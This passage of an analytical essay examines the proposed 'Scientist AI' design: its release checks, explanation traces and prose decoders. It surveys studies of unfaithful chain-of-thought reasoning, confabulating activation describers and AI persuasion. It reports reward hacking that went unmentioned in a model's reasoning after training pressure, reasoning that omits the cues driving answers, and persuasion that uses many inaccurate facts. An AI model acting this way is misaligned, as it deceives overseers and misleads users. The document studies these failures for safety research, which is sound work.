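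The condition helps by lowering the rate of "great" from 60% to 30%. But 30% is still twice the essay's 15% chance of a top grade, because the calculation still includes the tutor's fondness for the word. The condition also leaves the tutor's other habits in place. A reply made up entirely of true sentences can still open with a compliment and omit the essay's worst fault.

### Sampling facts and choosing messages

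The plan included sampling from the start. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the system's outputs as probabilities, but add that a network could provide them by learning to generate answers in proportion to their probabilities. They have in mind generative flow networks, which learn to produce each possible object with a frequency proportional to its score.

This needn't involve imitation. If a car won't start, the probabilities might be 0.7 for the alternator, 0.2 for the battery and 0.1 for the starter motor. A generator of this kind would then name the alternator in 70% of its runs, and could do so before anyone had suggested it. The probabilities concern the car, so the answer needn't reflect any mechanic's habits. But a user who sees only one run can't tell how uncertain the answer is. Three users in ten would read "battery" or "starter motor" with no sign that another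 fault was more likely.

The same sampling code produces imitation if the statements are about what a mechanic would *say* is wrong. An auditor checking whether a system imitates people therefore has to look at both what the statements are about and whether the code draws samples.

A program can also persuade people without sampling any human text. Suppose a shop has three messages advertising an extended warranty, and its program asks the Predictor how likely a customer is to buy after reading each one. The Predictor returns accurate probabilities of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.19, and the program sends the third message to everyone. With thousands of candidate messages and some information about each customer, the same procedure can tailor its persuasion to each person. The 2025 paper lists persuasive narratives for large-scale manipulation and tailored propaganda among the possible misuses of a Scientist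 AI. It also warns that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers.

The design's main safeguard here is the rule that every selection step outside the Predictor must use explicit, audited criteria (Requirement 5.19 of the 2026 paper). Bengio and colleagues give calibration, fit to the training data and predicted harm as examples of acceptable criteria. An auditor can easily find a line of code that picks the message with the highest predicted sales, whereas a chatbot's tendency to persuade is spread through billions of learned parameters. But a shop that wants to sell warranties has little reason to carry out an audit. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument, as well as the safety of agents that other people build around the Predictor.

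### What the release check screens for

The Scaffold's check for added harm works in log-odds, written "logit". For a harmful event H, the Scaffold withholds an answer if

logit Q(H | c, answer released) − logit Q(H | c, answer withheld) ≥ α,

where c is the context of the release, which can include earlier queries, and α is a threshold that the designers set. If the risk is 1% with silence and 1.1% with the answer, the difference is about 0.10. The Scaffold would withhold the answer at a threshold of 0.05 and release it at 0.2.

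The check screens only for the harm that the designers wrote into H. In one of the paper's examples, H covers severe mental-health harm among a chatbot's users. That check could stop flattery that feeds a dangerous delusion, but it would let "Your essay is great" through, because undeserved praise for an essay rarely causes severe harm. Designers could add users' false beliefs about their own work to H, but they would then have to define that harm precisely enough for the Predictor to score, which brings back the problems of wording.

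Text built from many answers creates a further difficulty, because a single number about a tutor's next word is unlikely to harm anyone, but the finished reply might. Suppose that each of the 3,200 answers behind a 200-token text raises the log-odds of harm by 0.001. Each answer passes a threshold of 0.05, but if the increases add up, they total 3.2, which raises a 1% risk to about 20%. Bengio and colleagues recognize that individually acceptable releases could combine in this way. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers or keeping a running account of the risk, and leave the details to future work.

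## Explanations built from statements the predictor has scored

Audited code can control which outside questions reach the Predictor, but the Scientist AI also has a learned component, the Explainer, that proposes its own statements. An explanation trace is a list of these statements that the system shows a user as the reasons for a probability.

A trace includes much of what a bare number leaves out. It also reintroduces choices about what to mention, in what order and in which words, and human persuaders use all of these choices.

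### From a query to a list of reasons

Suppose a lender asks how likely a restaurant is to be open in two years. The procedure that Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper would go roughly as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of statements, such as "The landlord will renew the lease", "The bank will extend the loan" and "The chef will stay". It can also arrange them in a structure, such as a chain, that shows which statements depend on which.
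2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, taking the earlier ones into account. Suppose that each gets 0.8.
3. The system draws truth values at random from these probabilities. All three statements come out true in 0.8³, or about 51%, of the draws.
4. The Predictor estimates the answer given the truth values drawn. Suppose that it gives 0.7 when all three statements are true.
5. The system repeats this with other draws and other sets of statements, and returns the average.

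No computer could finish a calculation over every statement that might be relevant to the restaurant, so the average approximates it. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth". Its statements can also describe why people say things. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio mentions a writer's intentions as one possible explanation for a text, so a trace could list a salesman's commission as a reason for his praise.

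Going through reasons can improve an answer because a neural network's immediate judgment may be poor. Bengio and colleagues compare the reasons to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression does. But a perfectly consistent Predictor would give the same probability whichever reasons it went through, even irrelevant ones. So as a Predictor improves, fewer choices of reasons would change its answer, which leaves more freedom in what the trace contains.

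Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe the explanation as a summary. A user could ask for a deeper justification of any part of it, as scientists do when they review each other's work. But they don't promise that the explanation will be complete. A physicist may know the equations for flowing water and still judge a stream by a fast intuition he can't put into words. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's intuitive answers to be hard to interpret in the same way, and often more precise than the explanations.

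### Why a bad reason should carry a penalty

The first reason to trust a trace is that its statements help determine the answer. When the Scientist AI answers through the Explainer, its estimate depends on the truth values of the statements, so different truth values can produce a different answer. A chatbot, by contrast, can produce an answer and then write a justification for it. Each statement in the trace also has its own probability, so auditors can check the calibration of both the reasons and the answers.

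Bengio and colleagues also argue that a rationale that only looks plausible will break the rules of probability. Suppose the Predictor, asked directly, gives the restaurant a 0.4 chance, but a trace includes the reason "The restaurant has a blue door", with a probability of 0.99, and concludes that the chance is 0.9. The overall chance would then have to be at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, which contradicts the direct answer. The law of total probability implies that the overall answer, P(y), and the answer given a set of reasons z, P(y | z), can differ by at most 1 − P(z). If the reasons are 99% likely to all be true, the answer based on them must be within one percentage point of the overall answer. The training objective penalizes a Predictor that violates such constraints.

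A dishonest Predictor could remove the contradiction by raising its direct answer to 0.89 as well. But its answers about the restaurant's loan, staff and neighbors would have to change too, because they must fit both the false claim and the data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a false reassurance built from scored statements can't be plausible at each step and harmful in its conclusion without creating a contradiction or distorting other answers. They add that if the Predictor's beliefs involved a scheming agent, and it could put those beliefs into words, the agent should appear in some traces, where auditors could find it.

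This is a good argument against reasons that misrepresent what follows from them, but a weaker one against reasons that make no difference to the prediction. If the Predictor gives the restaurant a 0.4 chance with or without the information about the blue door, its probabilities are consistent and the door can stay on the list. A user who sees it there may reasonably assume that it matters.

### A misleading trace made of likely statements

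Now suppose that three rounds of the procedure produce these results:

| Statements drawn as true | Chance that the restaurant is open in two years |
|---|---|
| A food hall will open next door | 0.2 |
| Roadworks will close the street next summer | 0.3 |
| The landlord will renew the lease, the bank will extend the loan, and the chef will stay | 0.7 |

The average is 0.4. Suppose a longer run gives the same average, so 0.4 fairly summarizes what the Predictor has learned.

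If the trace shows only the statements about the landlord, the bank and the chef, the lender will read that each is 80% likely and that the restaurant then has a 70% chance. Every line is well supported, and 0.7 really is the Predictor's estimate if all three are true. The trace is still badly misleading, because the system's answer is 0.4. Although each statement is likely, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them is false, and the restaurant would then have only about a 9% chance:

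0.51 × 0.7 + 0.49 × 0.09 ≈ 0.40.

These numbers are consistent with each other. When the reasons are only 51% likely to all be true, the answer that follows from them can differ from the overall answer by up to 49 percentage points, and here it differs by 30. If the set were 95% likely, the difference could be at most 5 points. So the trace should show the probability of the whole set next to the probabilities of its lines, along with the answers that follow from the other sets.

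The system would have the 51% figure available. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues want explanations to have "internal coherence", measured by the joint probability of the statements. In 2026 they require choices outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria, which also covers choices among coherent candidate outputs. A rule in the Scaffold that displayed only the most optimistic set would therefore have to be written down, and an auditor could object to it.

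The problem remains even if the trace includes the correct answer. Suppose the trace gives 0.4 and lists three facts: the lunch trade has grown this year (0.97), the reviews are good (0.98) and the owners have run a restaurant before (0.99). It leaves out a 0.6 chance that the rent will double. The restaurant has a 0.2 chance if the rent doubles and a 0.7 chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is 0.4.

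The listed facts are about 94% likely to all be true, so the answer given those facts must be within 6 points of 0.4. The answer can easily meet this condition because the Predictor accounts for the rent whether or not the trace mentions it. But the lender sees three encouraging facts beside a discouraging number, and he may decide that the system is too cautious and lend the money.

### Selection, order, emphasis and wording

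What the Explainer has learned to propose determines whether the rent appears. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for a generator that proposes scientific theories. They compare the possible theories to a landscape in which altitude stands for probability, and the generator to a person with poor sight who has only an altimeter. He can't be sure he has found all the mountains unless he visits every spot.

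They suggest giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate, so that it at least considers the ideas people have already had. The Predictor would still score each theory on the evidence. But the collection would reflect what people found worth writing about, which may include far more about bad chefs than about lease clauses.

The order of statements can change how strong an argument looks without changing its probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the chef leaves, a 30% chance that the owner sells, and a 27% chance that both happen. Starting with the chef gives 0.40 and then 0.68, the chance that the owner sells if the chef leaves. Starting with the owner gives 0.30 and then 0.90, the chance that the chef leaves if the owner sells. The product is 0.27 either way, but the argument that ends on 0.90 looks more convincing.

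Repetition works in a similar way. If "The rent will rise steeply" has a probability of 0.6, then "The landlord will charge a lot more" has a probability close to 1 once the trace includes the first statement as an assumption. The probability that both are true stays near 0.6, but the reader sees two reasons, the second of them nearly certain.

Scoring catches loaded words that add a claim. "The owners gambled the loan on a new kitchen" implies recklessness, so if the purchase was sensible, an honest Predictor should give it a lower probability than "The owners spent the loan on a new kitchen." But scoring can't help choose between "Nine in ten patients survive the operation" and "One in ten patients dies." Both are true in the same circumstances and should get the same probability, although patients may react to them quite differently.

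A preference for short explanations would remove some of the padding. Requiring a high joint probability already favors short lists, since ten independent statements with probabilities of 0.95 have a joint probability of only 60%, compared with 86% for three. The 2025 paper also proposes training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer. When the answer's probability is 0.4, the expected squared error is 0.24. Learning whether the landlord, the bank and the chef will all cooperate reduces it to about 0.15, while learning the color of the door leaves it at 0.24. This training would discourage including the door's color or the repeated rent increase, because both add length without further reducing the error.

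Keeping a trace short makes it harder to overwhelm the reader with arguments, but a short trace also tends to leave out qualifications. A minor reason for doubt takes up a line and reduces the uncertainty very little, so it is likely to be omitted.

### Where an Explainer could pick up rhetoric

Both Scientist AI papers cite the same earlier method for generating reasons. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, trained a language model to supply the reasoning between a question and an answer. Between "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", for example, it might put "She ate a mouse." They used a generative flow network, so each piece of reasoning Z should appear in proportion to its score, which was the probability that a pretrained language model gave to the whole text,

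R(Z) = p_LM(XZY),

where X is the question and Y the answer. The network that learned to write the reasoning also started as a pretrained language model.

This method can remove an inherited habit if the habit isn't part of the target. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for random whole numbers up to 100, it gave some numbers much more often than others. Ordinary reward training, with an equal reward for every valid number, made most answers valid but didn't correct this imbalance. Training with a generative flow network made all the numbers almost equally likely. The KL divergence, a measure of distance from the uniform distribution, fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

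For reasoning, however, the target was the language model's own probability for the text, which is higher for things that people often write. Suppose the model gives an anecdote a probability of 0.004 after the question, and gives the answer a probability of 0.5 after the anecdote. For a statistic, the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives a score of 0.002 for the anecdote and 0.0009 for the statistic. If these are the only candidates, the trained model will produce the anecdote about 69% of the time, even though the statistic makes the answer more likely. An Explainer trained on this target would favor the kinds of things people often write, even if training worked perfectly.

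With 50 worked examples of integer arithmetic, the method outperformed both standard fine-tuning and a common form of reinforcement learning by 63% in accuracy. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the reasoning was balanced, though balance would mean little for arithmetic. They point out that the method could also generate sets of natural-language statements, the form the Scientist AI needs, but they didn't investigate this.

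The Scientist AI would score its statements for truth, and the objective that Bengio and colleagues sketch in 2025 doesn't reward an explanation for sounding like human writing. The Explainer's starting point could still matter. They propose adapting existing language models to generate short explanations in the short term, but eventually want to train a system from scratch, because a model that imitates humans could bring human-like agency with it.

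The 2026 paper's rule against starting from a pretrained language model applies to the Predictor, and its ban on rewarding the effects of answers applies to the selection of Predictors. The paper doesn't specify a starting point or a separate training objective for the Explainer. If developers trained the Explainer on which explanations users found convincing, it could learn to argue for one side even if the Predictor scored every line correctly.

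Training the Explainer from scratch would avoid habits stored in an existing model, but the Explainer would still have to learn what an explanation looks like. Human explanations are the obvious source, and many of them argue for a side. An objective that rewards informative statements and ignores readers' reactions would discourage the Explainer from doing the same. How well this would work is unknown, but it is easier to test than most questions in this area, because researchers could compare the reasons proposed by Explainers with different starting points and the same Predictor.

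### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have studied whether this text reveals what caused the answer, and their experiments are the closest available test of explanation traces.

An early study by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. In others, the correct answer to every example question was "A". The cues reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers with arguments about the question. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the cue.

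Models trained to reason at length did better, but their explanations were still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

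A training accident at Google shows that pressure on the explanations themselves can make matters worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

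Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would therefore have seen a large improvement. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

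In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused them to disappear in the other run. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng also reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling their chains of thought. The more control a model has over this text, the less the omission of a motive proves.

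### Scored statements and free-form reasoning

In free-form reasoning, the answer doesn't have to follow from the text. A model can write an argument about physics but choose option B because a professor suggested it. The Scientist AI's answer depends more closely on its explanation, since the answer is an average over estimates that take the statements' truth values as given, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities.

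A neural network still makes the final step from the statements to the answer directly, with the whole context as input. Suppose the context includes the professor's suggestion and the trace lists only statements about physics. Given those statements, the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.5 to B being correct without the suggestion and 0.8 with it. The increase could be justified, since a professor's opinion is evidence, but the trace would omit a reason that raised the probability by 30 percentage points. Researchers could detect this by removing the suggestion, keeping the statements fixed and querying the Predictor again.

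Google's accident is relevant to the Scientist AI, whose training also puts pressure on explanations. Its penalty for inconsistency is less worrying than Google's penalty because it applies to probabilities that don't fit together, not to mentioning something unwelcome. The preference for brevity is riskier. If the Predictor's direct judgment already accounts for the restaurant's rent, omitting the rent shortens the trace by a line, and the answer of 0.4 stays just as accurate. Training could in this way move reasons out of the trace and into the network.

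Asking for more detail helps only with reasons already on the list. A lender can question the claim that the lunch trade has grown, but if the list omits the rent, he has to think of it himself. The system could find some of these omissions for him by testing many candidate statements and listing those that would change the answer most. The rent would rank high, because the restaurant's chance is 0.2 if the rent doubles and 0.7 if it doesn't.

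## Turning probabilities into prose and what readers take from it

Some users would accept a probability and a list of scored statements, but most people who ask a question want an answer in ordinary sentences. A company that built a chatbot on the Scientist AI would therefore need a decoder, which is any component that turns probabilities, or a network's internal states, into prose. The design permits one because Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to call tools other than the Predictor.

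Suppose a town asks whether its old dam will need major repairs within ten years, and the Predictor returns 0.35. A decoder could write "probably not" or "there's a real chance". Both are accurate, since the dam is more likely than not to avoid major repairs, but few people would ignore a 35% risk of such an expensive job. The council might leave the repairs out of its budget after reading the first phrase, but start saving for them after reading the second.

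If the decoder turns 0.35 into "experts disagree", it changes the subject from the dam to the engineers. The Predictor could return 0.35 even if every engineer agreed that the risk was 35%. The decoder would have replaced a scored claim about the world with an unscored claim about people's opinions, which undoes the work of marking the training data to keep the two apart.

How easily this can happen depends on how much freedom the decoder has in its wording.

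| Decoder | Input | Possible output for the dam | Freedom of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | A proposition and its probability | "The probability that the dam will need major repairs within ten years is 35%." | None |
| Fixed scale of words | A proposition and its probability | "It is about as likely as not that the dam will need major repairs within ten years." | None in use, but the designers choose the words and the cutoffs |
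| Summarizing language model | Probabilities, scored statements or a set of sampled answers | Any of the phrases above, or a page of advice | Almost unlimited |
| Describer of internal states | Numbers that record a network's internal activity | "Aging infrastructure, with doubts about the cost of repair" | Almost unlimited, with no released probability to compare it with |

### Templates and word scales

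A template doesn't add imitated human habits to the text, so if its output is misleading, the problem is in the probability or in the wording of the proposition.

Translating a probability into a fixed scale of words loses some of its precision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33%, "about as likely as not" for 33% to 66%, and "likely" from 66% upward. If the Predictor's estimate for the dam rose from 0.35 to 0.65, the town would still read "about as likely as not", even though the estimated risk had nearly doubled. Yet a drop from 0.35 to 0.32 would change the wording to "unlikely".

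The scale turns 0.35 into the same words for every user, so the wording can't be adjusted to please anyone. But readers interpret those words in their own ways. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they took the IPCC's phrases to mean. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than it should have and "very likely" a lower one. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. A decoder can therefore use familiar words with little loss of accuracy as long as it keeps the number beside them.

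### How a language model picks its words

A language model that learned from human text will choose between "probably not" and "a real chance" partly by the habits of the people who wrote that text, and those habits depend on the audience. Suppose that engineers who write to an owner hoping to avoid repairs use "probably not" 70% of the time, "a real chance" 20% and "experts disagree" 10%. When they write to campaigners who want a new dam, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. Suppose also that readers take the three phrases to mean 25%, 45% and 50%. A decoder that reproduced these habits would leave the owner with an average impression of

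0.7 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% + 0.1 × 50% = 31.5%,

and the campaigners with 42%, although the Predictor gave both of them 0.35. That is sycophancy of the kind that Botas and colleagues measured in chatbots' prose, and here it comes entirely from the decoder.

Bengio and colleagues require every selection outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. This rule would also be hard to apply here, because a language model makes a selection with every word it writes.

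Even without any slant, a summary may misreport the probabilities. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether language models can describe the range of answers they would give to a question. A good description might be "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille". The paper's measure, SelfReflect, works in four steps:

1. The model answers the same question 50 times, which shows how its answers are spread.
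2. The model, or some other method, supplies a one-string summary of the possible answers.
3. The researchers take a fresh answer from the model and hide one word. A second model guesses the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. They compare the two sets of guesses. If the summary contains the same information as the 50 answers, the guesses should agree.

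The measure is sensitive to small faults. In 94% of cases, it ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities, and its rankings matched people's choices almost as well as people's choices matched each other.

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 16 ordinary models on 3,000 factual questions. When they asked a model to summarize all its possible answers in one response, the summary was often no better than the model's single most likely answer, and sometimes worse. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the distance (multiplied by 1,000, lower is better) was 100 for the single answer and 113 for the summary. Asking the model to reason about the possibilities first raised it to 120. Four models trained to reason at length did no better.

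On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's step-by-step summaries listed several options even though its 50 answers agreed on one. This resembles hedging, but the prompt asked for all the possibilities, which may have led the model to add extra ones. Giving only the single most likely answer caused the opposite error, leaving out real alternatives on 46% of questions.

It worked better to have the model produce 20 answers first and then summarize them. The distance fell to 96 for the Gemma model and from 91 to 84 for Qwen. On a comparable set of questions, these summaries were about as good as those that people wrote from the same kind of material. So models can describe a spread of answers fairly well when they have it in front of them, but not when they must work it out without first writing the answers out. This is encouraging for the Scientist AI, whose decoder would start from explicit probabilities.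 However, the measure has little to do with tone. A summary that opened with a compliment to the user would probably score almost as well, because the second model could still guess the hidden words.

Developers could instead judge a text by what its readers come to believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained a model to write passages that help readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. Because human forecasts are expensive to collect, the training used simulated ones. The passages also improved the calibration of people's forecasts, which were at least as accurate as forecasts made from the passages of models trained for factual correctness. The benefit extended to scientific questions and to biographies, a task the training hadn't included.

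This training would push a decoder away from all three phrases for the dam. Under the squared-error rule, when the right figure is 35%, a reader's belief of 25% or 45% adds 0.01 to the expected loss, and a belief of 50% adds 0.0225. Writing "35%" would add no loss if readers took it at face value.

If they didn't, the same target could reward a false statement. Suppose readers worry about dams and add ten points to any risk they see. Their beliefs will be most accurate if the decoder writes "25%". Consequence-invariance forbids training the Predictor on the effects of a text. This example shows why one might want to forbid it for the decoder too, even when the effect is as harmless as an accurate belief.

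### Describing what happens inside a network

The Predictor may compute things that never appear in a scored statement. Researchers could look for them by having a language model describe the network's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state. But such a description can be fluent without being based on the activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the content of a description comes from the network under study or from the model that writes the description. They trained a target model on biographies of invented people. The describing model, which had not been trained on these biographies, received the target's activations and answered questions about details such as each person's country and favorite food.

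A describer trained to answer questions about activations named the right country 72% of the time when people's names fitted their backgrounds. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, so that names no longer hinted at the answers, accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and facts were both made up, accuracy was zero for every attribute. Given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, the describer gave answers that matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, so it had apparently been basing its answers on the names.

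The reverse experiment gave the describer facts that the target had never learned, and the describer named people's favorite foods correctly 45% of the time. These were small models, and in a related test a simple classifier that read the activations did about as well as the describers, so part of the failure may be that the facts were hard to find in the activations. That doesn't explain the 45%, though. A decoder could likewise write a paragraph that seems to explain the Predictor's 0.35 but is based on what the decoder itself learned about dams.

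More recent describers learn from the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together at Anthropic. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

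The descriptions can be useful. In one case, they suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it wrote the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, rebuilt the activation and fed the difference back into the model. The model then ended the line with a different word about half the time, mostly "mouse" or "house". The descriptions also contained signs that the model suspected a test when its written output didn't mention one.

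Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four describers that Anthropic had released. Using only the description, another model could pick the true continuation of the original text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text that the network had been reading. For a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A claim about a network's internal workings could be true without any support in the text, so these figures don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the network. But nobody can check most claims of that kind, and the results for claims that people can check give little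 reason to trust the rest.

Lek and colleagues retrained such describers on three open models and found that invented details became more common as the rebuilt activations improved. A false but related detail can help to rebuild an activation, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the detail is true. Their alternative training signal slowed the increase in invented details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models. One recovers the source text from the activation, and the other answers questions about that text, which people can inspect. This recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist and 9 points more of the detail than the best earlier method.

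These describers also show which human habits survive training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained theirs on summaries that Claude had written in short paragraphs with bold headings, and the describers kept that style to the end. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* deliberately added an odd habit by having Claude express a love of ancient Carthage in all the sample descriptions. After 200 rounds of reward training, fewer than 1% of the describer's texts still mentioned Carthage, probably because texts were limited to 150 tokens and praise for Carthage took up space without helping the reconstruction.

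False sample descriptions worked much better than irrelevant ones. When the samples were deliberately false, the trained describer explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version, even though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. One explanation is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that this accounts for most of the variation they explained.

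A tight length limit and a reward for information would probably remove compliments and anecdotes from a decoder's prose, but they wouldn't help the decoder choose between "probably not" and "a real chance", which are about equally short and informative.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds a more basic objection, that a good reconstruction does not test the reasons a description gives. If a description mentions hedging vocabulary and then gives a reason for the hedging, the second model may need only the mention to find the right activation. Testing the reason requires changing the state, as in the swap of "rabbit" for "mouse", and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts.

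### How confident readers become

Readers can come away from an accurate text too confident in what it says. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had three language models answer multiple-choice or trivia questions and explain their answers. Participants read the explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's own probability for it.

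The models' probabilities were fairly informative. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, so readers didn't get most of the information that the probabilities contained about the models' mistakes. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may have contributed, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models' confidence was low, and the models got only half to two-thirds of the final selection right. People who knew these systems from easier questions would expect them to do better.

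A second experiment varied the explanations' length and stated confidence. Each explanation began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual probability. There were three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about 9 words.

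Readers put the three expressions in the intended order. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they rated the right one higher 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest. A decoder could therefore make readers more confident in a claim just by writing more about it.

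Steyvers and colleagues also tested a simple word scale by analyzing only the responses whose wording matched the model's probability, with "not sure" for low values, "somewhat sure" for middle ones and "sure" for high ones. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at spotting wrong answers. Nobody used a system with this rule, and the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Still, the result is good evidence that three fixed phrases can convey useful information if they are chosen according to the model's probability.

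### Persuasion by volume of facts

In experiments on persuasion, the number of facts in a text has the largest effect on people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Members of the British public rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a debater for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

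The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a follow-up, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, and Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies in some conversations to the debaters' earlier length and pace. The unrestricted AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI only tied with them. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. But the AI's advantage probably didn't come from greater eloquence.

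*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from an earlier and much larger set of experiments, in which 19 language models talked to 76,977 people about 707 political issues. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well. Across these strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than one point.

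The extra facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have increased persuasion, since a model told to make up facts became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Removing warmth and personal appeals from a decoder's prose would therefore remove only a small part of its influence on readers. A paragraph that supports the dam's 0.35 with eight reasons for repairs and one against could change a council's views a lot, even in a dry tone. The effect would probably be smaller than in these conversations, because a decoder need not argue for a side or answer objections. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, but the single message still had an effect of about 7 points.

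Opinions are also easier to move than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an instruction to use information had nearly three times the effect of other instructions on support for a petition, but about the same effect as the others on how many people signed it. AI can still change what people do. In the same experiments, it raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The reasons for such changes in behavior are less clear.

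### Where a bare number fails

Reporting only numbers wouldn't prevent misunderstanding. In *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what that forecast means. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time tomorrow. A decoder that wrote "on three out of ten days like this, it rains" would have informed these people better than the number did. Wagner and Abend want models to report probabilities explicitly, but they accept words such as "likely a but possibly b" as well as figures.

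A number also gives a mistaken reader no reason to change his mind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied 2,193 Americans, nearly all of whom believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it. In most conditions, they then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Earlier experiments found that such conversations weaken these beliefs considerably, and Costello and colleagues removed one feature at a time to find out why.

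Most features mattered little. The conversations still worked when the AI was told to inform rather than persuade, when its replies were half as long, and when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. A single tailored message worked as well. Only removing facts and arguments greatly weakened the effect. The groups in the first experiment were just large enough to detect if the effect had halved, so smaller losses could have gone unnoticed, but the contrast with the version without facts is clear.

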